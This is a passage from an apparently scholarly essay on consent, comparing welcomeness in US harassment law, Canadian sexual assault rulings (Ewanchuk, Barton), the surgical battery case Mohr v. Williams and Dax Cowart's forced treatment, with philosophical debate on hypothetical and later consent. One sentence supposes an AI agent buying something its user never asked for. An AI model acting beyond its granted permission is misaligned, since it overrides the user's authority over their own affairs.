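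One defence of Rehnquist's ruling is that a man accused of making unwelcome advances must be able to argue that they were welcome, and he can hardly do so without evidence of how the complainant behaved. If she had sent him love letters, for example, the judge should consider them. This is a good reason to admit evidence of what she said and did to the accused, but a poor reason to admit evidence of what she wore or said to other people, and a court could admit the first kind without the second. American law has since moved in that direction. Under Rule 412 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which has covered civil cases since 1994, a judge may admit evidence of a victim's sexual behaviour or predisposition only if its value as proof substantially outweighs the danger of harm to the victim and of unfair prejudice.

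### The EEOC's guidance today

The EEOC issued a long guidance document on workplace harassment in April 2024. BlueHive's *EEOC Rescinds 2024 Workplace Harassment Guidance* reports that it replaced documents from the 1980s and 1999. On 22 January 2026 the commissioners voted two to one to withdraw all of it, but their dispute was not about welcomeness. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Vote Revokes Guidance Shielding Transgender Employees* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Texas had struck out the parts concerning transgender employees in May 2025. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against withdrawal, told Michigan Public (2026) that the majority could have removed the sections it disliked and kept the rest.

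Employers therefore lost the EEOC's most detailed account of how to judge a harassment claim, but the commissioners cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court. Boyle (2026) points out in *Federal*, a client note from the law firm DLA Piper, that federal, state and local laws against harassment are unchanged and that the EEOC may issue new guidance. An employee who sues under Title VII must still show that the conduct was unwelcome, because that requirement comes from *Meritor* and the cases that follow it.

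### The trailer in Edmonton

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Ewanchuk* (1999) also began with a job. In June 1994 Steve Ewanchuk, who sold custom woodwork, interviewed a 17-year-old woman in his van in the parking lot of an Edmonton shopping mall. He offered to show her his work in the trailer behind it. She deliberately left the trailer door open. He closed it in a way that made her think he had locked it, and she became frightened.

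He asked her for a massage and then massaged her. When he moved his hands towards her breasts, she pushed him away with her elbows and said no. He stopped, told her he was a nice guy, and soon began again. This happened repeatedly, and his advances became more serious. At one point he lay on top of her and she said nothing for a short time, because she feared that resisting would make him violent. Then she asked him to stop. The Court counted four occasions on which he learned that she was not consenting. He finally gave her $100, told her not to tell anyone, and let her out. She went home in distress and called the police.

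She testified that she had tried to look comfortable and relaxed throughout because she thought this would make an attack less likely. The trial judge believed her and found that, in her own mind, she had not consented to any of the sexual touching. The judge still acquitted Ewanchuk, on the ground that her behaviour could pass for consent, which the judge called "implied consent". The Alberta Court of Appeal upheld the acquittal two to one.

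The Supreme Court reversed it and entered a conviction without ordering a new trial. Justice Major explained that sexual assault, like most crimes, has two parts, a guilty act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). The guilty act is touching someone sexually without consent. The guilty mind requires that the accused intended the touching and knew that there was no consent, or was reckless or wilfully blind about it.

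Consent, as part of the guilty act, depends only on the complainant's state of mind. Her behaviour can help a court decide whether to believe her when she says that she did not consent, but if the court believes her, it must find that there was no consent. The trial judge had believed her but then considered again whether she had consented. Major held that Canadian law has no defence of implied consent to sexual assault.

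To decide whether the accused had a guilty mind, the Court looks at what he believed. He has a defence if he honestly but mistakenly believed that the complainant had communicated her agreement by words or conduct. Believing that she secretly wanted him to touch her is not enough. Canadian judges thus use a state-of-mind account of consent to decide whether there was an assault, and a communicative account to decide whether the accused is to blame. Bob, who knows only that Alice desires him, could not use that as a defence in a Canadian court.

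### What "wanted" means

In 1992 Parliament amended the Criminal Code to define consent as "the voluntary agreement of the complainant to engage in the sexual activity in question". Major quoted this definition, then wrote in the next paragraph that, for the guilty act, consent means that "the complainant in her mind wanted the sexual touching to take place". If "wanted" means "desired", the two definitions give opposite answers in the cases below.

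| | Did she desire it? | Did she voluntarily agree to it? |
|---|---|---|
| **She feels no desire but freely says yes out of affection.** | No | Yes |
| **She does not care either way and tells her partner to go ahead.** | No | Yes |
| **She desires a man, but tells him no.** | Yes | No |
| **She desires a man and has decided against sex with him. He touches her before she can speak.** | Yes | No |

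The affectionate woman is like many of the students in the diary study who agreed to unwanted sex. If consent required desire, her partner would have committed the guilty act of sexual assault. He would escape conviction because she said yes and he believed her, but it is absurd to say that he assaulted her without knowing it. A lawyer could reply that she wants the sex as a means of pleasing him, but that isn't true of the woman who doesn't care either way.

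Elsewhere in the judgment, Major rejects the idea that reluctance alone rules out consent. When a complainant says that she agreed out of fear, he writes, the question is whether she believed that she had to comply or be harmed, not whether she would have preferred to avoid the sex. He is discussing fear, not defining consent in general, but the remark would make little sense if a lack of desire already ruled out consent.

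The Code states that there is no consent where the complainant expresses, by words or conduct, a lack of agreement. So the woman who says no does not consent, whatever she desires. By the same rule, Sue did not consent, because she resisted Sam, even though she wanted him to go ahead.

The last case is the hardest test of Major's wording, because the woman has not expressed anything. Suppose that Alice desires Bob, has decided not to sleep with him, and wakes from a nap on the sofa to find his hand under her shirt. Bob has arguably not committed the guilty act if "wanted" means "desired", but he has if consent means agreement, and he knows that she never agreed. The second answer must be right, because it follows from the definition that Parliament chose and fits Major's explanation of why assault is a crime, which is that control over who touches one's body lies at the core of human dignity.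 Alice exercises that control by deciding, and she has decided against it. Her combination of attitudes also occurs in real cases, since some women who have described a rape to researchers also reported wanting sex beforehand.

Major's use of "want" did no harm in this case, because the young woman in the trailer had neither desired the touching nor agreed to it. He wrote of what she "did not want or consent to" as though the verbs were interchangeable. He was correcting a judge who had relied on her outward behaviour, so he stressed what was in her mind and had no reason to separate her desires from her decisions. The word could mislead in a different trial, where a defence lawyer might prove that a complainant was attracted to the accused and invite the jury to conclude that she "wanted" what he did.

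### How Canadian courts phrase the test now

Later judges have increasingly used a better phrase, "conscious agreement." In *R. v. J.A.* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada described consent as the complainant's conscious agreement to every sexual act in an encounter. In the same court's *R. v. Barton* (2019), Justice Moldaver, for the majority, gave the Code's definition and explained it as conscious agreement, but in the next paragraph repeated that consent means the complainant "in her mind wanted" the touching.

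Cindy Gladue, a 36-year-old woman of Métis and Cree ancestry and a sex worker, bled to death in Bradley Barton's hotel room in Edmonton in June 2011. Barton admitted causing the fatal injury, but claimed that it was an accident during sex to which she had agreed, or to which he honestly believed she had agreed. A jury acquitted him. The Supreme Court of Canada ordered a new trial for manslaughter, and the dissenting judges would have retried him for murder as well.

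By Barton's account, he and Gladue had agreed on a price of $60. A person who sells sex usually agrees for the money, so whether she wants the sex is a very poor guide to whether she consents. Moldaver did not use Gladue's desires as a guide to her consent. The question he set for the new trial was whether she subjectively consented to the particular thing Barton did to her.

Barton's defence relied heavily on what he took to be signs of consent. He testified that they had done something similar the night before, that she knew what she was coming for, and that she moaned with pleasure. His lawyer told the jury that there were no signs of disagreement. Moldaver wrote that a lack of protest, similar sex on an earlier occasion, the woman's being a sex worker, and the accused man's own guess about what she is thinking are not substitutes for communicated consent. A man who treats any of them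 as one has made a mistake about the law, which is no excuse. Nor can he rely on a belief that she agreed in advance to whatever he might want to do. He must also have taken reasonable steps to find out whether she was consenting.

To keep lawyers' attention on this point, Moldaver renamed the defence from "honest but mistaken belief in consent" to "honest but mistaken belief in *communicated* consent".

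*Barton* also shows that a complainant's private life can be examined in court under a test of consent, just as it can under a test of welcomeness. The jury heard Barton's detailed testimony about the previous night, although the trial judge had not held the hearing that the Code requires before a court admits such evidence. The Supreme Court treated this as the trial's central error. The Code bars anyone from arguing that the sexual nature of a woman's conduct on other occasions makes her more likely to have consented, while *Meritor* contains no comparable rule.

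"Conscious agreement" has since become a standard formula. The Saskatchewan Court of Appeal used it in *R. v. Wesaquate* (2022) to explain what the Code requires, citing the Supreme Court's decisions in *J.A.* and *G.F.* The legal publisher SCC Online summarises a ruling in which consent requires a person to form a conscious agreement in her own mind. To be capable of agreeing, she must be able to understand what the physical act is, that it is sexual, who her partner is, and that she may refuse. A person can feel desire without understanding any of these things. For example, a very drunk woman may feel strongly attracted to the man beside her but not understand that she can refuse him.

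The legal scholar Lucinda Vandervort goes further and describes the Canadian definition as *communicated* voluntary agreement. This accurately describes what the accused must believe, but it does not quite fit *Barton*'s account of the guilty act, since Moldaver says that an assault can occur even if the complainant does not express her lack of consent.

### Why the two courts ask different questions

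The American justices were interpreting a law against discrimination at work. They thought Congress meant to target every kind of unequal treatment of men and women in employment. Rehnquist quoted an earlier court's remark that having to "run a gauntlet of sexual abuse" to earn a living can be as demeaning as the harshest racial insults. An employee can be demeaned in this way even if she consents to every act, because the harm lies in having to deal with the advances at all.

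The Canadian justices were interpreting a law against assault, which protects people from being touched without their agreement. A single touch can be enough for assault, whereas a single clumsy invitation will not normally make a workplace abusive. A court that finds for the employee under Title VII typically orders the employer to reinstate her, pay her lost wages or stop the harassment. A Canadian criminal court can send a man to prison, so the prosecution has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt and show that he was at fault.

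Each test would work badly in the other area of law. If consent were the only test for harassment, an employer could defend a supervisor who had worn a woman down until she said yes. A man could be guilty of a crime under a welcomeness test because his wife had agreed to sex without being glad that he suggested it.

The difference is smaller where a man uses his position to get agreement. Under the Canadian Code, consent does not count if the accused induced it by abusing a position of trust, power or authority. If Taylor had used his power over Vinson's job to get her to agree to sex in Canada, he might have been guilty of sexual assault even when she agreed. Under Canadian law, the trial judge in her case would have had to ask why she agreed before calling the relationship voluntary.

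### Willingness

The American Law Institute's *Updated "Consent" Definition* (2016) uses another word, defining consent as "a person's willingness to engage in a specific act of sexual penetration or ...". The institute, the private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that produces the Restatement, also publishes the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws for legislatures to adopt or adapt. The definition was part of a revision, lasting years, of the code's 1962 article on sexual offences. Members approved a later draft of the revised provisions in 2022, according to the institute's *Sexual Assault and Related Offenses*.

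Willingness requires neither desire nor express agreement. It covers the woman who says yes out of affection and the one who doesn't care either way. Under the 2016 text, a court may infer willingness from a person's behaviour, including inaction, in the light of all the circumstances. For example, two people who have been together for ten years and start kissing in the kitchen have not usually said that they agree to anything, but both are willing. The willingness must be for a specific act, so being willing to kiss does not amount to being willing to have intercourse.

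The word "willing" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a person has accepted what is happening, or only that she would accept it if asked. The owner of the borrowed bicycle was willing in the second sense, and her neighbour still took it without permission. If the definition included that sense, courts could find consent based on what a person would have said, which is hypothetical consent. The definition's reference to a specific act suggests that the drafters meant the first sense, though they did not say so.

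A clear verbal refusal such as "No" or "Stop" establishes that there is no consent, so Alice's desire for Bob would not help him once she had turned him down. A complainant need not have resisted, but the jury may take her lack of resistance into account, which is where the American text differs most from Canadian law. In the trailer, the young woman said no, and Ewanchuk stopped and then started again while she lay still. Under *Ewanchuk*, a man who has heard a no must get an unequivocal yes, in words or conduct, before he touches the woman again, and silence does not count. Under the 2016 definition, later consent can override a refusal, and a court may infer consent from inaction. A jury that heard about the closed door and her fear would probably not infer it, but a defence lawyer could still argue that her stillness meant she had changed her mind.

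In *Article 213 of the American Law Institute’s Model Penal Code*, Murphy (2023), the project's associate reporter, explains that the definition of consent was among its most disputed parts. NACDL (2016), the national association of criminal defence lawyers, thought an earlier version went too far. It objected that between yes and no there is a "maybe", and that nobody should go to prison under a law that leaves unclear how to treat it. Defining consent as willingness does not remove that difficulty, because a woman who is of two minds may be unable to say whether she is willing, and the man has even less evidence.

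MacKinnon objected from the other side. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (2022) draft lists both her and Ferzan among the project's advisers. In "Rape Redefined", abstracted in The ALI Adviser's *Sexual Assault Posts*, she proposes to drop consent from the definition of rape, because she considers it an inherently unequal concept, and to expand the idea of force to include inequalities between the parties. A prosecutor in a case like Vinson's could then point to Taylor's power over her job without first proving that she was unwilling. It is hard to say which inequalities should count, since nearly every couple differs in age, income or status, and most of them do each other no wrong.

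## An operation on the ear the patient had not agreed to: Mohr v. Williams

Taylor and Ewanchuk wanted something for themselves, according to the complainants. Cornelius Williams, an ear surgeon in St Paul, Minnesota, maintained that he had only treated a dangerous disease, and his patient had come to him for treatment. Her case is therefore a better test of whether knowing what a person wants can replace her permission.

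### What happened to Anna Mohr

According to Justice Brown's opinion for the Minnesota Supreme Court in *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), Anna Mohr consulted Williams about trouble with her right ear. He found a large hole in the eardrum and a large polyp in the middle ear, and suspected disease in some of the ossicles, the small bones that carry sound. He advised removing the polyp and the diseased bones. She talked to her family doctor, saw Williams once or twice more, and agreed. Williams had also looked into her left ear, but a blockage prevented a full diagnosis. He did not tell her of any disease there, and she later testified that the ear had never troubled her.

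Once Mohr was unconscious, Williams examined the left ear properly. He found a small hole high in the drum and dead bone in the wall of the middle ear. The right ear was less diseased than he had expected. He consulted Dr. Davis, a physician who was there at Mohr's request, and Davis agreed with him about the left ear. Williams then operated on that ear, removing part of the drum and scraping away the diseased bone. He gave the right ear other treatment.

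Mohr sued for assault and battery. She said she had not consented and the operation had greatly impaired her hearing. Williams said the ear had threatened her health and he had operated skilfully. The jury awarded her $14,322.50, but the trial judge thought passion and prejudice had led the jury to set the sum too high, and he ordered a new trial. Both sides appealed, and the Supreme Court upheld the judge's orders.

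Brown called the operation "in every way successful" and thought the evidence fairly showed that it was generally beneficial. He did not explain how this fits with Mohr's claim that she could hear less well afterwards. Perhaps he meant that Williams had removed the disease. Mohr did not say that she got what she wanted and sued anyway. We would have to imagine that her hearing improved to make this a case of that kind.

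Williams argued that Mohr had consented through Davis, who heard about the left ear and raised no objection. Brown replied that Davis had come to calm a nervous patient, and that nothing showed she had authorised him to agree to a different operation. Williams also claimed that the ear's condition was an emergency, and Brown left that question to a jury. But Brown rejected, as a matter of law, the argument that a skilful operation done without malice cannot be a battery. If Mohr had not consented and no emergency justified going ahead, Williams had committed at least a "technical" assault and battery. Because the case was civil, Mohr did not have to prove an unlawful intent, as a criminal prosecutor would have.

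Brown laid down the rule but did not find that Williams had broken it. At the retrial a second jury awarded Mohr $3,500, about a quarter of the first sum. The trial judge nevertheless gave judgment for Williams, apparently because he thought the evidence proved an emergency. Justice Lewis (1906), in *Mohr v. Williams*, reversed that judgment but left Williams free to ask for another trial. Lewis asked why, if the left ear was so dangerous, Williams had found it blocked and then done nothing about it for nearly three weeks. Lewis also corrected the account of Davis, who had treated Mohr's sister, not Mohr, and had come only to guard against the effects of the anaesthetic.

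### Wanting to hear well and agreeing to an operation

Mohr presumably wanted two healthy ears, and an operation on either would have served that end, but she had authorised an operation only on the right. Brown compared her consent to a contract, reasoning that a patient who weighs the risks of an operation and agrees to it authorises her doctor to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". Her consent therefore did not cover the left ear, however similar the two operations were.

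People who share a goal often disagree about how to reach it. Mohr might have preferred a milder treatment for the left ear, a second opinion, or to wait. She also had more reason to be cautious about the left ear because, as far as she knew, it was her good one, and a person who accepts the risk of surgery on a bad ear may still refuse it on a good one.

Williams was probably right that Mohr was mistaken about which ear was good, but she needed to hear that from him, and he could have told her when she woke up. Mohr was afraid of the anaesthetic, and waiting might have meant going through it again. Many patients in her position would have preferred him to operate straight away. But he could not know from her fear how she would weigh a second dose of anaesthetic against the risk to her hearing.

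Unlike the patient in the Restatement's tonsils example, Mohr had no attitude toward an operation on her left ear, because she did not know that anything was wrong with it. Even a court that accepted unspoken willingness as consent would have found no consent.

Brown gave weight to benefit and good faith only in setting the damages. If Mohr won, he wrote, the jury should consider the disease Williams meant to cure, the beneficial nature of the operation and Williams's good faith. Benefit should count because compensation makes up for a loss, and a useful treatment reduces the loss. Good faith is harder to explain, because a surgeon's good intentions do not make the injury any less severe. Perhaps part of the damages is for the insult, which is smaller when a surgeon hopes to spare his patient a second operation than when he wants the practice.

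### Why the decision was hers

Brown quoted a textbook's statement that the patient must be "the final arbiter" of whether to take her chances with an operation. This suggests an argument against treating wants as permission. If a decision belongs to a particular person, only her deciding can settle it. Her wants are among the things she will consider. Someone who knows them can often guess what she will say, but she has not yet said it. If he goes ahead, he has made the decision himself, even if she would have made the same one.

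The philosopher David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, illustrates this kind of authority with an example about salt. His daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. He appreciates her concern, but if he insists and she still refuses, he thinks she offends against his autonomy, even though salt has nothing to do with his deepest commitments. He calls the value at stake "sovereignty", meaning having the last say over something, and distinguishes it from "nonalienation", a person's interest in living by the commitments central to who she is.

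Enoch holds that when sovereignty is at stake, what a person would have agreed to makes no difference, because the power to consent has no effect unless someone uses it.

Enoch's argument is about hypothetical consent, but it is even stronger against treating desire as consent. A person who would have said yes at least makes the decision in an imagined case, whereas Alice desires Bob but would say no.

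David Owens, whose view Renzo draws on, explains why anyone should have such authority by what he calls a "permissive interest". Mohr, for example, had an interest in its being wrong for a surgeon to open her left ear without her permission. Parmigiani (2020), in *Los intereses “permisivos” y el poder (moral) del consentimiento*, thinks that Owens's theory helps with some cases of consent, but that others are better understood through a person's own reasons for action. One might also doubt that an act can become wrong because somebody would benefit from its being wrong. But we can accept that the decision about her ear was Mohr's to make without accepting Owens's explanation.

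### A nap in a stranger's house

Mohr had a grievance whether or not the operation left her worse off. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein illustrates the point with an example in which he lets himself into your house while you are at work, using burglar's keys that do not damage the lock. He puts on clean pyjamas and a hairnet, naps in your bed, and leaves everything as he found it. He has wronged you, even though he has done you no harm in any ordinary sense.

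In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, Ripstein argues that cases like this are a problem for John Stuart Mill's view that the state may restrict what people do only to prevent harm to others. He would replace Mill's principle with a "sovereignty principle", based on each person's independence.

People probably condemn the napper partly because a man with burglar's keys is frightening, regardless of whether he does any harm in the story. But tenants also object when a landlord they trust lets himself in to admire the view.

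The nap shows that a wrong need not involve harm, but it doesn't test whether a want can replace permission, because the owner presumably does not want a stranger in her bed. Suppose instead that she is going away for a week and would like somebody to sleep in the house so that it doesn't look empty. She mentions this to a friend in a café but does nothing about it. A man at the next table finds out where she lives, lets himself in and sleeps there every night. When she learns of this, she is horrified.

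He did not give her what she wanted, since she wanted somebody she trusted, but he could not have learned that from the conversation he overheard. An outsider seldom knows in that much detail what someone wants, and choosing the person was most of what she had left to decide.

### The case for acting on a known want

If Mohr had woken up with better hearing and been delighted, she would surely not have sued. But she might still have had a complaint, since people often have complaints they do not press. When the bicycle's owner laughs and tells her neighbour not to worry, she seems to be letting him off, which makes sense only if he has done something wrong. Some owners would say instead that there was nothing to apologise for, and between close friends they would often be right.

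Someone can also be happy with an act and still mind that nobody asked. In an example Enoch takes from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, a colleague would gladly lend you his book but would resent your borrowing it without asking. Someone who thinks wanting is what matters can reply that the colleague also wants to be asked, so you frustrate that want by taking the book. But anyone who says this concedes that knowing he was happy for you to have the book was not enough. His resentment is also reasonable only because the book is his to lend. It would be unreasonable for him to resent his neighbours for painting their own front doors without consulting him.

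A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, will find this less persuasive. She may see little to object to if the operation went well and the patient is pleased. She can still support a rule that surgeons must ask, because surgeons make mistakes about what patients want and asking usually takes little effort. Mohr's case is good evidence for such a rule, since surgeon and patient disagreed even about whether the operation had helped. But this justification depends on the risk of error. If a surgeon somehow knew that his patient would be glad, and that nobody would trust surgeons less as a result, a consequentialist might see nothing wrong with operating without asking.

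Enoch sets out a related argument that the patient's hypothetical consent does not help justify the operation. Suppose it is permissible to operate because she would consent. She would consent for reasons, such as wanting to hear and fearing the disease. Those reasons then seem to justify the operation on their own, and her consent is a by-product of them. Hurtig raises a similar puzzle about actual consent in *Consent and Normativity*. Reasons for and against any act exist before anyone consents to it, and he finds it mysterious how consent could add or remove any. He concludes that consent never makes an impermissible act permissible.

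Enoch replies by comparing consent with solubility. Several different physical structures might make a substance soluble in water. If a biologist wants to explain something that happens to any soluble substance, "it is soluble" is a better explanation than a description of one structure. Similarly, an unconscious patient might accept a blood transfusion because she fears death, because she trusts doctors or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may go ahead in all of these cases and only these, the transfusion is permissible because she would agree, whatever her reason. The same is true of actual consent. Williams did not need to know whether Mohr wanted her right ear treated to enjoy music or to stop her sister nagging her.

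This shows that consent can make a moral difference of its own, but it will not persuade a consequentialist, who can treat "she agreed" as a convenient summary of the patient's interests. A consequentialist could also count the patient's loss of control as a bad result, which would be closer to the argument from authority. But defenders of that argument would still disagree with the consequentialist about a patient who refuses when the benefits outweigh her loss of control. The consequentialist would have to say that the surgeon should operate, at least if he could do so without undermining people's trust in surgeons. I don't know of an argument that should move someone who accepts this and also sees nothing wrong with the nap. Real surgeons can rarely be so sure of the results, so on either view they should normally wait and ask.

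The remaining objection comes from people who accept the right-holder's authority but think she exercises it in her mind. On their view, a willing owner has already consented, so the neighbour who takes her bicycle has permission without knowing it. Keiser (2022), in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, states a deliberately simple version, on which a person consents to whatever she does not oppose. Read literally, this would mean that Mohr consented to Williams's operation, because she could hardly oppose an operation she had never heard of. Keiser does not offer it as a serious definition and notes that people may prefer things they do not consent to.

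The serious versions require more. Hurd requires an intention that the other person do the act, and Alexander requires a waiver of one's objection. Mohr neither intended that the surgeon operate on her left ear nor waived her objection to it, so a state-of-mind theorist should agree that she did not consent. The same goes for the bicycle's owner, unless she had already decided, without telling her neighbour, that he could take it whenever he liked.

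Theorists disagree about that case. John Kleinig, whom Hurtig quotes, thinks that the neighbour "has no business" taking it until the owner communicates her consent. Hurtig answers that a legislature can give people rights they have not heard of, and he sees no reason why an owner cannot do the same. In *Permissive consent* (2016), Manson replies that consent changes another person's reasons in a special way, which depends on intending that person to recognise it, and that nobody can do this in the mind alone.

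Keiser thinks both sides are partly right, because a state of mind and a signal can each give permission, depending on the context. She also points out that someone who acts without good evidence of another person's state of mind risks wronging them. This seems to describe the neighbour fairly. If the owner had made up her mind, he was lucky not to have gone against her will.

### Friends who borrow without asking

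Close friends take each other's books, coats and phone chargers without asking, and nobody thinks they are doing what Williams did. They usually have a standing permission, which is permission given in advance for a class of acts, as well as the knowledge that the other won't mind. Such cases therefore don't usually show that a want gives permission. A friend may say outright, "Take anything you like from that shelf." More often the permission develops over time. A man borrows a friend's novel and mentions it later, and she says "of course". The next week she takes his umbrella. After a year of this, each has shown the other what they may take.

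His permission comes from her consent rather than from her wanting him to read her books, as cases with only one of the two show. If he takes a novel on the evening she had planned to finish it, she does not want him to have it, but he has not wronged her, because he was entitled to rely on their arrangement. If they quarrel and she tells him to ask in future, he may no longer help himself, even though she still likes him to read her books and he knows this.

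He must ask until she lifts the new rule, whether or not she wants him to. A defender of wants will say that she now wants him to ask. Perhaps she does, but she might also have regretted the rule as soon as she made it and be too proud to say so.

Knowing what she wants still helps him judge how far her permission extends. She never gave him a list, so he works out for himself that he may take the paperbacks but not the signed first edition, and certainly not her diary. He is interpreting a permission she gave, whereas the neighbour who took the bicycle had no permission to interpret.

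Standing permissions generally cover less as the stakes rise, so it is best to be explicit when the stakes are high. Friends who share umbrellas do not gain a right to each other's savings, and after *Barton* a man in Canada cannot rely on a supposed blanket agreement to sex. Williams could have asked Mohr beforehand whether he might operate on whichever ear proved worse. If she had understood the question and said yes, his operation on the left ear would not have been a battery. The scope of a general permission also matters when an AI agent buys something its user never asked for.

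One example, which Enoch credits to Dougherty, fits neither explanation well. A stranger gently touches a sleeping passenger to wake her when the train reaches the last stop. They have no history together, so she has not given him a standing permission, but he does nothing wrong. Enoch suggests that in such cases, that she would agree may only be evidence that the touch is permissible. It might be permissible because of a custom among passengers or because a tap on the shoulder is so slight, but neither reason would justify a surgeon in operating without consent.

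### Emergencies

Brown allowed two exceptions to the need for express consent. If an injured person is unconscious and needs prompt attention, a doctor may do what is reasonably necessary to save life or limb. If a surgeon performing an operation the patient agreed to finds an unexpected condition that endangers her life or health, he may extend the operation to treat it. Williams could not simply rely on the second exception. He had found the disease through a separate examination, after concluding that the operation Mohr had agreed to was unnecessary, and a jury had to decide how urgent the disease was.

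Brown said that the law implies consent when an injured person is unconscious. This is a fiction, since the person has not agreed to anything. Enoch offers a better explanation. He thinks sovereignty is not relevant in the same way to an unconscious patient, so it can be enough that she would have agreed, and doctors with more time may try to predict what she would choose. Another better explanation is that people may sometimes act without permission when enough is at stake. In Keiser's example, you may take somebody's car without consent to drive a sick child to hospital, even if this wrongs the owner.

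Mohr was unconscious too, but only because Williams had her anesthetized, and she could have answered within hours. A case Enoch adapts from Mill shows why this matters. You are about to step onto a bridge that you don't know is unsafe. We share no language and the interpreter has not arrived, so I hold you back. I may do that while you cannot understand the warning, but it is much harder to justify holding you back once the interpreter has explained the danger and you still want to cross. A doctor has the same difficulty justifying treatment when a patient is awake, understands that he will die without it, and refuses.

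## A burned patient treated against his will: Dax Cowart

Dax Cowart was awake, knew that he could die without treatment, and refused it. His doctors treated him for months anyway. He was later glad of his life, but he never stopped saying that the doctors had wronged him.

### Fourteen months of treatment

In 1973 a propane gas explosion in East Texas killed Cowart's father and severely burned Cowart, a 25-year-old veteran. Abbott (2019) writes in *Dax Cowart died* that Cowart asked the farmer who found him for a gun to shoot himself, and the farmer refused. Cowart then travelled for hours without pain medicine to the burn center at Parkland, in Dallas.

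He spent 14 months in the burn unit and in rehabilitation. Every day, staff put him in chlorinated baths and removed dead tissue from his wounds, with very little pain relief. He repeatedly asked them to stop. One night he crawled out of bed and tried to throw himself out of a window, but someone found him in time. He survived his burns but lost his sight.

His doctors in Dallas and Galveston disregarded his refusals because they considered him mentally incompetent to decide, according to Winslade's *A Tribute for Dax Cowart (1947-2019)*. A psychiatrist examined him and concluded that he was competent, but the doctors continued treating him with the agreement of his mother, who was his surrogate. In *Please Let Me Die*, a 1974 documentary, Cowart argues calmly that they should respect his decision, although he was heavily medicated at the time. He later complained that a patient in his position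 cannot win, because doctors can blame his refusal on the pain, or on the narcotics if they give him any.

Cowart decided to die while he was in agony and soon after losing his father, so it is reasonable to worry about his decision. He may have been unable to believe that the pain would ever end. But whether to endure the pain was part of what he was deciding, and he was the best judge of whether he could bear it. He also kept refusing treatment for too long for anyone to attribute it to a passing mood. Winslade thinks he was clearly competent. Bioethicists now take for granted that a competent patient may refuse even lifesaving treatment, but the idea seemed radical in the early 1970s.

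Cowart later married, graduated from law school and campaigned for patients' rights. He died of cancer in 2019, aged 71. He said that he was glad to be alive, and also that his doctors should have respected his refusals and let him die. So he endorsed the outcome of the treatment but not the treatment itself. (This is approval of something already done, not the approval of one's own desires that Frankfurt described.)

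Cowart's view is that of one famous burn patient. Other survivors may think their doctors were right to ignore their refusals, and those cases are harder to judge.

### The idea that later approval can justify an act

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin asked in *Paternalism* (1972) when people may restrict someone's liberty for his own good. He thought parents may restrict their children's liberty because children cannot yet judge their own interests. But he saw a moral limit to this power, because the parent is wagering that the child will one day see that the restriction was wise. Dworkin called this "future-oriented consent", which he said concerns what the child will come to welcome, not what he welcomes now.

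Dworkin did not extend the wager to adults like Cowart. He distrusted theories on which someone who coerces an adult is carrying out that adult's own will. Instead, he asked which restrictions fully rational adults would accept in advance, as insurance against their own mistakes. He thought they would reject an absolute ban on suicide, for example, but might accept an enforced waiting period, because people often decide to die while they are frightened or depressed, and the decision is irreversible. By this reasoning, Cowart's doctors might have been justified in treating him at first and asking him again when he was calmer. But 14 months is hard to justify as a waiting period, especially when the patient is in so much pain.

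Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, remarked that Dworkin had not followed up his idea, and she built a general theory around consent. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes her conditions. The person may consent before the interference, consent explicitly afterwards, or be disposed to consent if asked or given a relevant piece of information. In her master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), Carter had written that consent does not justify the interference if somebody obtained it by "warping" the person's preferences, or if it rests on ignorance or a logical error.

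Cowart's doctors cannot use Carter's theory to defend what they did. Cowart had decades to consent afterwards, and he knew what the treatment and the life it led to were like, but he still said they should have stopped. To defend forced treatment with her theory, a doctor would need a patient who later consents. Suppose Ruth has equally bad burns and refuses treatment just as often, but ten years later she tells her doctors, "You were right to ignore me, and I consent to what you did."

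### Whether permission can come afterwards

Ruth's doctors need permission when they lower her into the bath, and at that moment she is refusing. As Van De Veer argued, it is reasonable to believe that a person has a right until he gives it up. He found it "surpassingly mysterious" how later consent could remove a right someone had earlier.

Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, makes this point with the example of Billy, a four-year-old who would skip his vegetables and eat only ice cream. His father must decide tonight whether to withhold the ice cream, so he can't use a test that depends on what Billy will think as an adult. Billy might welcome the rule at twenty and resent it again at thirty. A bus might kill him before he forms an opinion, and it would be absurd to say that the accident made his father's rule wrong.

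The best reply is Chwang's *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009), which argues that consent in advance has the same weakness. Suppose a patient refuses an operation, but somebody tricks the surgeon into thinking she agreed. If we judge acts by the facts, the surgeon lacks permission through bad luck. If we judge them by what people reasonably expect, he acts permissibly, but so does someone who has excellent reason to expect consent later, even if the other person dies before giving it. Chwang adds that there is nothing mysterious about a present power that depends on the future, since a bank lends you money today because you will repay it.

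Chwang is right that luck can spoil both kinds of consent. But the surgeon in his example believes that the patient has agreed, whereas Ruth's doctors have heard her refuse and are relying on her changing her mind. The comparison with a loan doesn't help either, because a borrower needs the bank's agreement before he takes its money, and he couldn't take it without that agreement just because he was going to pay it back.

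Chwang's account of consenting afterwards raises another difficulty. He says people who do this adopt an attitude of not minding, meaning they give up any right to press charges or demand compensation, and he wonders whether this is the same as forgiveness. But there is something to forgive only if someone did wrong. If a guest breaks your window and you tell him to forget about the cost, you cancel his debt, but he owed it until then. Ruth can release her doctors in the same way without showing that they owed her nothing on the day of the bath.

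The distinction hardly matters when the stakes are low. A graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's article in his dissertation and only then asked permission. Chwang had no wish for him to cite it but did not mind, and told him so. Nobody would worry much about whether the student had wronged Chwang before getting that answer.

Chwang considers a man who has sex with women despite their refusal, because he has good reason to believe they will change their minds afterwards. Chwang first suggests that we are imagining women who are later grateful, and that if they simply didn't mind, the man was arguably permitted. Few readers will accept this. His better answer is that sex requires special rules, and that a refusal at the time usually outweighs consent at some other time. But he mentions intimacy as what is at stake, and it is hard to think of a greater intrusion on a man's body than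 scraping his burns while he begs you to stop. If a refusal carries special weight in sex, it should carry similar weight in Cowart's case.

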